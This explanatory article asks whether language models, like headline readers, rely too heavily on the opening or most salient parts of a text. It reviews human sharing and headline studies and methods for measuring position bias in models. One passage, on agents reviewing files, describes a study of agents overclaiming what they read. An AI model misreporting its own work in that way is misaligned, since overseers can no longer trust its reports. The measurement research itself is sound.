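# Do language models reason from part of a text, as headline readers do?

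## What headline reading is, and what the comparison with models claims

Headline reading is judging a news story by its headline, and perhaps the few lines of blurb under it, without reading the article. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, may do something similar. People now ask them to summarise reports, answer questions about contracts and sort the news, and the models' answers can rely too heavily on a document's opening or its most striking line when the fact that matters comes later. The general term for this is partial reading, which means basing an answer on less of the available text than the task calls for. Someone who only wants to know who won an election is not reading partially if they stop at an accurate headline, because their question requires no more.

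Research on people came first, and its results are more mixed than the popular picture of the headline reader.

### Links that people share without opening

The best-known number comes from *Social Clicks* (Gabielkov, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2016), which estimated that 59% of the links to five news outlets shared on Twitter were never clicked there. The study covered the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the New York Times and the Huffington Post for a month in the summer of 2015. It matched tweets with click counts from bit.ly, a link-shortening service that these outlets used. The data included 2.8 million shares and 9.6 million clicks.

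That figure depends on a correction. The team found links through a 1% sample of tweets, which is far more likely to include a link that many people post than one that a single person posts. So they gave each link a weight of 1/(1 − 0.99^s), where s is the number of times people shared it. A link with one share then counts a hundred times, and a link with a hundred shares about 1.6 times. The correction raised the percentage of links with no clicks from 22% to 59%. The unclicked links are therefore mostly ones that hardly anybody shared, and together they made up only 15% of all shares.

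People who repeated this finding turned it into a claim about readers. In 2018, the Newseum Institute tweeted that most people do not read an article before they share it, and cited the 59% as proof. The statistician Lumley (2018), in *Read me first?*, objected that the data don't show whether the person who posted a link had read the story. That person may well have read it on the newspaper's own site before posting the link. Lumley also suspected that most of the outlets repeating the number had not read the study.

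*Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar, Snyder and colleagues, 2024) addresses the question more directly, using Facebook data. It analysed over 35 million public posts with links from 2017 to 2020 and found that about 75% of the forwarded links were shared by people who had not clicked on them. According to Penn State, Sundar's university, the analysis covered links that Facebook users in the United States had shared more than 100 times, so it leaves out the obscure links that dominate the Twitter figure. People more often shared political content without clicking on it when it matched their own leaning. The sample also included 2,969 links that fact-checkers had marked as false, which users shared more than 41 million times without clicking on them.

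This is much better evidence that people share articles they have not opened, but clicks are still an imperfect measure of reading. Some of these people will have seen the article elsewhere, and some who did click will have closed the page at once. Facebook's *Private environment data tables*, which documents what appears to be the same measure, adds that such shares can also be a sign of organised campaigns to spread a link, where the sharer was never a reader.

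### What a headline does to understanding

Clicks don't measure what people learn from a headline. Anspach, Jennings and Arceneaux (2019), in *A Little Bit of Knowledge*, tested what people learn from an article preview. 990 American adults were randomly assigned to read a full Washington Post article about the safety of genetically modified food, look through a mock Facebook feed that included a preview of the article, or read nothing. Everyone then took a six-question quiz. Both the article and the preview contained the answers to three of the questions. On those three, the article readers averaged 2.21 correct answers, the feed readers 1.32, and the people who read nothing 1.16. So people learned something from the preview, but very little, with a clear gain on only one of the three questions.

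The same experiment is a common source for the idea that headline readers think they know more than they do. Anspach and his co-authors measured overconfidence as the number of answers a person believed were right minus the number that were right. They report in their abstract that preview readers are overconfident, but their regression gives a narrower result. Among people of average temperament, those who saw the feed were less overconfident than those who read nothing, by about 0.3 of a question. Seeing the feed went with more overconfidence only among people with a high "need for affect", a taste for strong emotions. Headlines could still plausibly create false confidence. According to *Informed participation?*, a paper on news channels and political participation, people judge how much they know partly by how familiar a topic feels and how easily they take in information about it. A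 headline can make a topic feel familiar and easy to take in without teaching the reader much about it.

Reading an article does not always correct the impression left by its headline. *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments with headlines that were accurate but stressed a secondary point. Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* gives the details. In the first experiment, 51 students read stories in which, for example, burglaries had risen slightly in the short term but fallen substantially over the long term. Half saw a headline about the downward trend, and they scored 58% on a quiz afterwards. The other half read the same article under the headline "Number of Burglaries Going Up" and scored 46%. In a second experiment, with 47 students, a headline about the culprit made people rate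 a photograph of the victim or the prosecutor less favourably.

Misleading headlines did different damage in factual stories and opinion pieces. According to a New Yorker passage quoted in StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014), readers of the factual stories remembered details less well but still drew sound inferences, because the mismatch was plain enough for them to correct for it. With opinion pieces, the headline did not impair readers' memory but changed their judgement of the subject. Ecker and his co-authors propose that this happens because the headline steers how readers interpret everything after it, and because readers struggle to update a first impression once they have stored it.

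A larger pair of experiments found that clickbait wording had no detectable effect on polarisation, trust in the media or how many facts people retained. Munger, Luca and colleagues (2020), in *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust, and Learning*, gave people the same article about a jobs report under different headlines. One plain headline was "Trump economic policies working", and its clickbait version began "Democrats won't like this economic news". Complete data came from 1,608 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for paid online tasks, and 1,303 people recruited through Facebook advertisements. The Facebook experiment is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because 31% of its participants dropped out when they had to open the article, compared with 6% on Mechanical Turk, according to the 2019 preprint.

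The two results can both be right, because Munger's clickbait wording added emotion to a headline without directing the reader to a different fact, while Ecker's headlines pointed to the wrong trend. This would mean that an emotional headline does little harm to someone who goes on to read the article, and a misdirecting one does some. Ecker's 51 students alone would be weak evidence for the harm from misdirecting headlines, but Carcioppolo, Lun and McFarlane (2022), in *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning*, point the same way with 1,674 participants. The effects were small. Among people who had the full article, an exaggerated headline lowered scores on a three-question recognition test by 0.19 of a point compared with an accurate headline, and a headline in the form of a question lowered them by 0.26.

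### Why stopping early often makes sense

News writers expect readers to stop early. Under a convention called the inverted pyramid, they put the most important facts in the first sentence or two, then the supporting detail, then the background. An editor short of space can cut from the bottom, and a reader can stop at any point and still have read the most important parts. Each paragraph matters less than the one before it, so a person with ten minutes and twenty stories will usually learn more from reading twenty openings than two complete articles.

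Some participants in the experiment by Carcioppolo and his co-authors saw only the headline, which gives a rough measure of what people miss by not reading the article. When the headline was accurate, they scored 0.38 of a point lower out of three on recognition than readers of the whole article, and 0.20 lower on comprehension, which tested whether they could apply what the article reported. The average loss in comprehension across all headline types was 0.51, so misleading headlines account for most of it. An earlier experiment of theirs, which used a single story about white wine and skin cancer, found a larger loss in recognition for accurate headlines, 0.73 of a point. The researchers also suspect that their questions were too easy, which would make headline readers seem to have learned more than they did.

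Reading only the top of a text works under two conditions. First, the top must represent the rest. *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?* points out that headlines have to attract readers as well as summarise the story, and these aims can conflict. Second, the text must put the most important information first, as news stories do. A contract may put the decisive exception in clause 34, a log file from a failed program often has the error near the end, and later messages in a long email thread may reverse the first.

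### What a language model does with a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces its answer one token at a time. Apart from what it learned in training, it can use only what fits in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. That text consists of the user's question, any documents supplied with it, and the answer so far. The largest windows hold several long books.

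Attention is the operation by which information moves between tokens. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers and revises these lists over many layers of calculation. In each layer, for each token, it computes a set of weights over the tokens that this token may draw on. The weights add up to one. The model then takes an average of what those tokens carry, in proportion to the weights, and uses it to revise the list. A token with a weight of 0.3 contributes a good deal, and one with a weight of 0.0001 almost nothing. So the model does not skip page two in the way a person does, since every token in the window goes through the calculation, yet a passage can still end up with next to no effect on the answer. (A large weight in one layer does not guarantee a large effect either, so researchers usually test the answers as well as the weights.)

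An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. It can search, open files or run commands. The results go into its context window, and it then chooses the next step. A file the agent has not opened is not in the window.

Primacy is extra weight on what comes first in a text, and recency is extra weight on what comes last. Salience is how much a passage stands out through its wording, format or role, apart from its position. A headline normally comes first and is also salient, so to separate the effects of position and salience, an experimenter has to move the headline to the bottom or put an unremarkable sentence at the top.

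### Three kinds of partial reading

People who complain that a model worked from "partial context" may mean very different failures. Suppose a 60-page bridge inspection report opens with "No urgent defects" but records a cracked bearing on page 41, and someone asks a model whether the bridge can open to traffic.

In one version, called uneven weighting, the model has the whole report in its context window but answers yes because the opening line affects its answer more than page 41 does. The nearest human case is Ecker's students, who also had the full text. An experimenter can check for uneven weighting by moving the passage about the bearing to the front, without rewording it, and seeing whether the answer changes.

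In another version, the inspectors send their report in instalments, and the model declares the bridge safe after the third. This is premature commitment, which means giving a definite answer before the necessary evidence has arrived. Breaking news puts people in a similar position. *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* (2015) describes how early reports of an event often get its cause wrong and people keep relying on the mistaken cause after a correction. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, a more recent experiment with invented news events, also found this continued reliance, and found that explicitly reminding people of the original error reduced it. Answering too soon and failing to revise are separate faults, and a model could have only one of them. The natural test is to stop the text at several points and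 record the model's answer at each.

In the last version, an agent with a folder of files opens the summary and two of the nine annexes, then gives an answer about the whole inspection. The problem is low coverage, where coverage means the share of the source that the agent opened. The human counterpart is the Facebook user who forwards a link without clicking on it. The evidence is the record of which files the agent opened. Rearranging the text might fix uneven weighting, but it doesn't help with an annex that never entered the context window.

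### The comparison as three claims

"Models read like headline readers" bundles together three claims, and any of them could hold without the others.

The first claim is that models over-weight early or prominent text, meaning that position or prominence changes the answer more than the content warrants. A good summary deserves more influence than a stray paragraph on page 30, so a fair test keeps the content fixed and changes only the place or the format. A similar test can vary the wording. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) shifted four Chinese models' ratings of news events by rephrasing the headlines. The direction of any effect also matters, because a model that favoured the end of its input would be reading partially but would not resemble a headline reader.

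The second claim is that models learned this from web text. Web text includes a great deal of news and other pages that put the main point first, and a model trained to predict them could come to rely on openings. The rival explanation is that the network's design favours certain positions whatever text it trains on. Training the same design on differently arranged text, or checking for the bias before any training, would help tell these explanations apart. If the web-text explanation is right, models may be using a newspaper reader's shortcut on documents that don't put the main point first.

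The third claim is that models are confident when early or prominent text misleads them. Testing this requires comparing confidence with accuracy, specifically in cases where the opening is misleading, much as Anspach and his co-authors compared the answers people believed were right with those that were. A wrong answer would do less harm if the model expressed doubt than if it sounded certain. The human half of the comparison is also weaker here than most people assume, since the average preview reader in Anspach's experiment was less overconfident than someone who had read nothing.

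## How over-weighting of part of a text is measured

Testing whether models over-weight early or prominent text is fairly easy, because an experimenter can move or rewrite a passage and ask the same question again. But it is hard to change only one thing at a time and to know how much the answer should have changed.

### Moving one fact through the input

The basic design is the position sweep, in which the experimenter gives a model a question and a set of passages, one of which contains the answer, and varies only that passage's position. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 documents and put the one containing the answer first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. They asked 500 questions per language at all five positions. The documents were unrelated, so their order carried no information, and a model that used them all equally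 well would score the same at every position.

In a multiple-choice version, the correct option was always A, then always B, and so on. Because each letter always appears in the same position, this version cannot distinguish a preference for the letter A from a preference for whichever option comes first.

The measured effect of position also depends on the surrounding text. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a whole maths problem at different positions in three kinds of filler: other problems with worked solutions, other problems without solutions, and ordinary prose from Wikipedia and the news. In inputs of 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash's accuracy fell by 88 percentage points when the problem moved from the end to the middle of the worked solutions, but didn't fall in ordinary prose. Across the first five models tested, 76% of the wrong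 answers matched the answer to a filler problem when the target problem was in the middle, against 22% when it was at the end, which suggests that the models had often solved the wrong problem. A test with only one kind of filler therefore measures the effects of position and distraction together, and Zhang and colleagues concede that their evidence doesn't fully separate the two.

A passage inserted into a document can also stick out, so *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025), a study of search systems, left its texts unchanged and grouped questions by where the answer already appeared, from the first 100 characters to beyond the 500th. However, each group contains different questions. BM25, one of the systems tested, matches keywords regardless of where they occur in a text, yet it scored 76.6 out of 100 for ranking quality when the answer was in the first 100 characters and 81.4 when it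 was between the 400th and 500th. Position can't explain that difference, so the groups must differ in some other way.

### Turning the scores into one number

Researchers usually condense a sweep into a single figure. The permutation gap is the best accuracy minus the worst over all the orderings tested:

gap = max(accuracy) − min(accuracy)

The Position Sensitivity Index, or PSI, expresses the loss as a share of the best score:

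PSI = 1 − min(score) / max(score)

In an invented example, a model answers correctly 92% of the time when the fact is at the start of the input, 80% when it is in the middle and 90% when it is at the end. The gap is 92 − 80 = 12 points, and the PSI is 1 − 80/92 = 0.13, meaning that accuracy is 13% lower at the worst position than at the best.

Models with the same gap can have quite different PSIs. A weak model that scored 20%, 8% and 18% would also have a gap of 12 points, but its PSI would be 0.60. A model that scored 30% everywhere would have a perfect PSI of zero. Yu, Han and Park (2026) therefore read PSI alongside the average score when they apply it to search systems in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?* Comparing texts of different lengths also needs care, because *PosIR* (2026), a benchmark for search systems, found that PSI tends to rise as documents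 get longer.

Neither the gap nor the PSI shows which position had the highest score. Both would be unchanged if the invented model had scored 80% at the start and 92% in the middle, even though it would then do worst at the start, where a headline reader does best. Testing the comparison with headline readers therefore requires the score for each position.

### How much of a gap is chance

Suppose the invented model had 50 trials at each place, the number that Zhang and colleagues used. It then gave 46, 40 and 45 correct answers. If the trials are independent, the standard error of the difference between the best and worst places is

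√(0.92 × 0.08/50 + 0.80 × 0.20/50) = 0.068, or 6.8 points

The 95% interval around the 12-point gap runs from about −1 to 25 points, so the data are compatible with no difference. Fisher's exact test gives a probability of about 0.15 that chance alone would divide the errors between the two places at least this unevenly.

Even this overstates how reliable the gap is, because the formula picks the best and worst places after the scores are in. The gap can never be negative, so noise can only push it up from zero. A model with no position bias, correct 87% of the time wherever the fact was placed, would still show an average gap of about 8 points in this design, and a gap of 12 or more in roughly one run in five.

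More trials narrow the interval. With 500 at each place, the interval around the same gap would run from about 8 to 16 points. Asking the same questions at every place and comparing the results question by question also usually removes some of the noise.

When Zhang and his co-authors reran one condition with a different random seed, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.2 with the problem in the middle rose from 76% to 90%. They also made 27 comparisons between placing the problem at the end and in the middle, with worked solutions as filler, and set a strict threshold because so many comparisons raise the chance of a false alarm. Six drops passed the threshold, but a fall from 98% to 74% did not. The very large drops in their data are therefore reliable, but a drop of about ten points is weak evidence about any one model.

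### Deleting and replacing text

A deletion test removes part of the text and checks whether the model's answer changes. A truncation test does the same by cutting everything after a certain point. In the invented bridge report, an experimenter could ask whether the bridge can open, then delete page 41, which describes the cracked bearing, and ask again. If the answer is yes both times, with equal confidence, that page had no effect on it.

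If deleting a passage leaves the answer unchanged, that doesn't always mean the model ignored the passage, since the same information may appear elsewhere in the text. Deletion also changes more than the content, because it shortens the text and moves everything after the cut. Replacing words avoids this second problem. In *RIFT*, Jin, Dong and Li (2026) replaced single words with others of the same kind and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer shifted. This method detects effects too small to change the answer, but it is noisy. When they replaced the same word in two different ways, the two sets of effects correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71. They used the average of both.

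In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) tested embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that search systems use to compare meanings. They removed up to half of a document's sentences from the beginning, middle or end, then compared the shortened document's list with the original's by cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The median similarity was 10.6% lower when they removed half of the sentences from the beginning than when they removed half from the end.

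That result shows that the openings had more influence. It doesn't yet show that they had too much.

### When the opening deserves more weight

Deleting the first paragraph of a news story changes a good human summary of it more than deleting the last. So a model that favours the opening may be right to do so. This is the main confound in the field, and it affects any test on natural documents that compares parts of unequal importance.

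Front-loading also occurs outside news. Yu and colleagues had a language model write search queries about the beginning, middle and end thirds of Wikipedia articles. They kept a query only if three ranking models all scored the intended third at least 0.3 higher than either of the others. This left 335,650 queries about beginnings, 62,904 about middles and 82,682 about ends. The beginnings apparently contained far more material that a query could single out, although the ranking models may be biased towards beginnings.

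To separate bias from good judgement, an experimenter has to break the link between a sentence's position and its importance, for example by shuffling the sentences. Lee and colleagues first estimated how much each sentence contributed to a document's embedding by finding the weighted mix of single-sentence embeddings that best reproduced it. They then shuffled the sentences and repeated the estimate. Earlier sentences still received more weight, and because the order was now random, writers' habit of putting important sentences first could not explain this. The correlation between position and weight was weak, though, at −0.08 to −0.13 depending on the type of model.

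Shuffling a text may put a pronoun before the thing it refers to, or a conclusion before its argument, so the model reads a document unlike anything its users would supply. Position-controlled text is often better. The experimenter keeps the sentences readable and either puts the same fact at each position in turn or draws equal numbers of questions from each part of the document, as Yu and his co-authors did for their balanced training set. Moving the one document that contains the answer among unrelated documents also avoids confounding position with relevance, because the document is equally relevant wherever it appears.

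### Scoring a summary

A text has no single correct summary, so researchers compare a summary with its source. They can divide the source into equal slices, measure how well the summary represents each one, and plot the results as a coverage curve. Coverage here means the share of the source that the summary represents, regardless of which parts the model opened.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, used three slices. They computed the cosine similarity between the summary and the beginning, middle and end of the source, and counted a summary as biased if its similarity to the beginning exceeded its similarity to the middle by more than 0.05. Their primacy score is the share of summaries that meet this condition:

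primacy score = (number of summaries with s_beginning > s_middle + 0.05) / (number of summaries)

The scores, between 4% and 8%, are hard to interpret. The sources were news interviews and product reviews in their natural order, so the scores also reflect how important the openings really are. The formula ignores the end of the source. There is also no count of summaries that lean towards the middle by the same margin, though some would lean each way by chance. The similarities come from an embedding model, and Lee's results suggest that such models give extra weight to the first sentences of whatever they encode. This weighting alone could make a summary look closer to the beginning of its source if it follows the source's order. Having people or a model check which individual facts each summary keeps would avoid the embedding problem, but it would take more work.

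### Swapping the headline

The headline swap tests salience by keeping the event fixed and changing the headline's wording. Zhou and Zhang took 60 events, half real and half invented, and wrote five headlines for each: one neutral, one with a negative verb, one with emotional wording and an approximate number, one with a positive slant and one in the passive voice. Models rated how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was, both on five-point scales. The researchers then subtracted the neutral headline's ratings from those of the other four.

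The severity rating is the better measure of bias. The event is equally severe under every headline, so the rating should not change with the headline. A slanted headline, however, is more misleading than a neutral one, so a model that rates it as more misleading is correct.

It also matters whether the model sees the article. A model given only a headline has no other evidence to weigh, so it can't entirely avoid following the headline. Zhou and Zhang therefore repeated the test with the article body attached. The shift that remains is closer to the effect seen in Ecker's students.

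Some of the headlines changed several features at once, so the experiment can't show whether the emotional words or the approximate number produced the effect. The 16,591 valid responses come from only 60 events plus 29 pairs of real headlines. Responses about the same event are not independent, and the reported differences have no confidence intervals that allow for this. The design varies only wording, so it can't separate the effect of salience from that of position.

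### Checking what an agent opened

When a model works as an agent, part of the evidence is much more direct. The transcript records every command and what came back, so researchers can check which text reached the context window. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, did this for agents that had to review collections of files, using three measures:

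- A file counts as touched if at least one line found nowhere else in the collection appeared in the agent's tool results. Seeing the filename is not enough, but a search that returns one such line is.
- The share of lines read is the percentage of these unique lines that appeared, which gives the depth of reading.
- A planted defect, or "needle", counts as read only if every line required to identify it appeared, even when those lines sit in several files.

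Touching a file is a very lenient standard, since 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines. The needle measure is stricter and is a better test of whether the agent saw what mattered, but it depends on the researchers having listed the right lines in advance. They checked this by confirming that a model given only the relevant files reported each defect, stopped reporting it once they removed it, and needed all the listed files. The measure also predicted which defects agents reported in the main experiment. They reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read and 1.8% of the others.

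A transcript cannot show how the model used a line after loading it. An agent may load a whole file and give page 41 no weight, and its reading would still count as complete on all three measures. The count of touched files also cannot establish whether the agent described its work honestly. To check that, Smyth and colleagues had another language model compare the final report with the list of touched files, which requires a judgement that the counts don't.

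### Why attention weights are not enough

Attention weights seem to offer an easier way to measure influence than these experiments. The model already computes them, so a researcher could plot which parts of a document receive the most weight and call those parts influential.

An attention weight only describes how much one token draws on another in one layer. Its effect on the answer depends on what information the other token holds at that layer and how later layers use it. For example, the last token of a sentence may already hold much of the sentence's meaning, so a text's opening line can shape the answer even when the model draws directly on few of the line's words.

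Early evidence against using attention weights to measure a word's importance came from an older type of network. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) showed that very different attention weights could lead to the same prediction. Their classifier gave a hostile film review a score of 0.01, or strongly negative, with much of its attention on the word "waste". They then found weights that favoured other words, notably "was", and left the score at 0.01. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) concluded more mildly that attention is a noisy guide to importance and can't be relied on.

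Attention weights are even less reliable for questions about position, as Jin and colleagues found with recent, small models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. They tested two popular methods that combine attention weights across all layers. Attention rollout adds up every route from a word to the answer, and attention flow treats the layers as a network of pipes and calculates the greatest possible flow. In 383 of 384 prompts given to the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the words exactly from earliest to latest, whatever the words were. The measured effects of replacing those words had almost no relation to position, so a researcher who relied on attention flow would have wrongly reported a strong primacy effect.

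The reason is a matter of counting. In these models a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so information from an early token can travel to the answer through any of the tokens in between. With L layers, the number of routes from a token d places before the answer is the binomial coefficient

C(d + L − 1, L − 1)

In a model with 28 layers, information can reach the answer by 28 routes from the token just before it and by about 3 × 10²⁷ routes from a token 100 places back. A method that adds up routes will therefore give early tokens more weight, almost regardless of their content.

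Attention weights still contain useful information. When Jin and his co-authors scored each word by its single strongest route instead, the scores correlated with the replacement effects at 0.52 to 0.68. Their texts had at most 307 tokens and their largest model had 4 billion parameters, so we don't yet know how well this works for a long report and a leading model.

Interventions give firmer evidence than plots of attention weights, which cannot show whether a pathway affects the answer. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) used multiple-choice prompts in which a passage came before the question and options, and blocked the options from drawing on the passage. Accuracy fell by 26.8% on average, so the pathway does affect the answer.

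### What the standard benchmarks leave out

Most published scores for long texts come from designs much less tightly controlled than these. Zhang and colleagues audited 11 long-context benchmarks and found that none controlled position, filler and length together for reasoning tasks. Two of them, Needle-in-a-Haystack and RULER, vary position systematically, but mainly for finding or tracking information. BABILong and LongReason test reasoning and control position to some extent, though not as their main aim. InfiniteBench controls position in only some tasks. The remaining six, including LongBench and SCROLLS, either leave the relevant information wherever it falls in the text or shuffle documents without reporting results by position.

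A benchmark of that last kind would give the invented model a single score of about 87%, which wouldn't show that the model does worse when the answer is in the middle of the text. The score would be higher if most of the benchmark's answers were near the start.

The team also searched developers' official documentation for results on seven families of long-context benchmarks, covering one recent flagship model each from DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Moonshot and Zhipu. None of the 28 possible long-context results appeared in a main results table, compared with 20 of 28 for coding and agent benchmarks. The audit supports the case for the team's own test, and it covers a selection of 11 benchmarks. It dates from May 2026 and includes only Chinese developers, so it doesn't show what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report.

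## Does the place of a fact change the answer?

Studies that report accuracy by position have often found a U-shaped curve. In the classic result, *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2024) found that models answered questions best when the relevant passage was at the start or end of a long input and worst when it was in the middle. A headline reader's accuracy would instead be highest for facts at the top and keep falling toward the end.

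### The U-shaped curve of 2023

The team used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each answerable from a Wikipedia paragraph. With each question, the model received 10, 20 or 30 short passages, only one of which contained the answer. A search system chose the others as plausible distractions, picking the passages most relevant to the question that did not contain the answer.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo lost more than 20 points when the passage containing the answer moved to the middle. It scored 88.3% when given only that passage, and 56.1% when given no passages and answering from what it had learned in training. Its worst scores with 20 and 30 passages were lower than its score with none.

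The U shape did not appear in every case. In a simpler test, models had to find one random string of characters in a list of up to 300 pairs and return the string paired with it. Claude-1.3 did this almost perfectly wherever the pair was, while GPT-3.5-Turbo again did worst when the pair was in the middle. Putting the question both before and after the text made the models nearly perfect at this test but hardly changed the U shape for the Wikipedia passages.

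### How full the context window is

Later studies disagreed about whether the U shape exists. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, noticed that these studies had used inputs of very different lengths. An input of 8,000 tokens fills one model's context window and takes up a sixteenth of another's. So they measured length as a share of the window:

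relative length = input length / size of the context window

They tested six open models, with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and filled between 6% and 100% of each window. Somewhere in the filler they placed a short passage containing facts such as "John's kitchen is marble-floored" and "Ethan is in John's kitchen". One question asked for a stated fact (is John's kitchen marble-floored?) and another required an inference (is Ethan in a marble-floored room?). The passage came first, in the middle or last, and the team compared each end with the middle:

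primacy = accuracy(first) − accuracy(middle)

recency = accuracy(last) − accuracy(middle)

When both are positive, the curve is a U, and their sum is its depth. On average, the U was deepest when the input filled about 38% of the window for stated facts and about 25% for inferences. Once the input filled more than half of the window, accuracy fell steeply for the first position, to the level of the middle or below it, but not for the last. In a full window, models tended to do best when the fact came last, then in the middle, then first, whereas a headline reader would do best when it came first.

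This could explain the earlier disagreement, since Liu and others who found the U shape used inputs of up to about 6,000 tokens, while it did not appear in a benchmark with inputs of about 100,000 tokens. But one of Liu's own results doesn't fit. If 30 passages came to about 6,000 tokens, then 20 came to about 4,000, enough to nearly fill the standard GPT-3.5-Turbo's window but only a quarter of the extended version's. The two versions should therefore have produced different curves, but their curves almost coincided. So the share of the window filled probably matters, but it can't be the whole explanation.

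Veseli and colleagues conclude from the paired questions that most of the position bias in reasoning comes from failing to find the fact. When a model got the stated fact wrong, it answered the matching inference correctly only 35% to 52% of the time, depending on the model, about the rate expected from guessing on a true-or-false question. When it got the fact right, it answered the inference correctly 72% to 82% of the time, and the position of the passage made much less difference.

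### Model size and language

The models in these two studies are now old. Li and colleagues' sweep of 20 documents, published in October 2026, covers eight models from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, to DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The table gives the gap in percentage points between the best and worst positions, with extended reasoning switched off.

| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
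|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

These gaps are far smaller than the one Liu found for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Li and his co-authors attribute the smaller gaps to model size, but their results support this only in part. The smallest model clearly has the largest gap, averaging 8.0 points across the four languages. Size matters much less among the other models. DeepSeek-V4 averages 4.1 points, the same as Qwen3-8B, which is a tiny fraction of its size.

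Many of the small gaps may also be chance. If a model had no position bias and answered 80% of 500 questions correctly, the gap between its best and worst positions would still average about four points, assuming its results at the five positions were independent. Asking the same questions at every position reduces this noise, perhaps by half, but GPT-5.2's gap of 2.1 points is still hard to distinguish from zero. Some bias probably remains, because most of the models did slightly better at the two ends than in the middle, and chance alone would not produce that pattern so often.

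Part of the improvement since 2023 may come from an easier test. Li's other 19 documents were mostly unrelated to the question, whereas Liu used a search system to pick distracting passages that seemed most relevant to it. Running current models on Liu's original passages would show how much the models themselves have improved.

The average gap was 3.1 points in English, 4.0 in Chinese and 4.6 in both Arabic and Spanish, though GPT-5.2 had its smallest gap in Arabic. Language made a much bigger difference in the team's multiple-choice test. With a prompt to think step by step, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3-32B's was 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic. A developer who checks a model for position bias only in English could therefore miss a serious problem.

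### Reasoning before answering

In the multiple-choice test, letting models reason by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt reduced Qwen3-1.7B's gap in English from 15.3 points to 5.1, and DeepSeek-V4's from 8.1 to 1.5. GPT-5.2's gap stayed at 3.6 points.

Thinking models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Li and his co-authors call them "almost immune" to position bias. With thinking switched on, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored more evenly across the options in the multiple-choice test, and both it and DeepSeek-V4 scored more evenly across positions in the document test. These results are encouraging, but both models come from one developer, and V4 had little bias to remove in the multiple-choice test.

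To find out why thinking helps, the team examined 65 document questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without it. In 38.4% of them, the model without thinking had failed to reconcile conflicting information in the documents. In another 27.7%, it had cited documents to support its answer but left out the most relevant one. The rest had no clear explanation. Thinking may therefore help because the model compares several documents before answering, which gives a passage in the middle another chance to affect the answer.

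### When the question itself moves

*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (May 2026) seems to contradict all this. Zhang and colleagues moved a maths problem from the end of the input to the middle, and accuracy fell sharply in four models that were new at the time. The table gives the falls in percentage points when the filler was other maths problems without solutions.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
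|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32 | 16 | 18 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 56 | 44 | 54 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20 | 38 | 34 |
| GLM-5.1 | 36 | 40 | 50 |

DeepSeek-V4, which appears in both studies, had a gap of 2.7 points in Li's English document test but lost between 16 and 32 points here, with thinking switched on. MiMo-V2.5-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 also had thinking switched on. As a group, the three models did no better than GLM-5.1, which had it switched off, so the immunity that comes from reasoning evidently doesn't extend to this test.

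Li and his co-authors always put the question after the documents and move only the document that contains the answer, whereas Zhang's test moves the question itself. The model gets a long stack of unsolved maths problems and has to work out which one to solve. Zhang's paper does not give the wording of the prompt that was supposed to make this clear. People usually put their request at the end, so a model could easily mistake a problem in the middle of the stack for background material.

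The errors fit this explanation. As the previous section reported, 76% of the first five models' wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to one of the filler problems. The matching problem was sometimes, but not always, the last one in the stack. With 8,000 tokens of worked solutions as filler, all of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers in the middle position matched the last filler problem. With unsolved problems, 57% matched some filler problem but only 5% matched the last one. Some matches will be coincidences, because answers to school maths problems are often small whole numbers.

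The newer models also did much better when the filler problems came with worked solutions. At 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 4 points when the target problem was in the middle, while Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 each gained 2. MiMo-V2.5-Pro still lost 32. The solutions probably helped because they left the target as the only unsolved problem, which made it obvious which one to solve.

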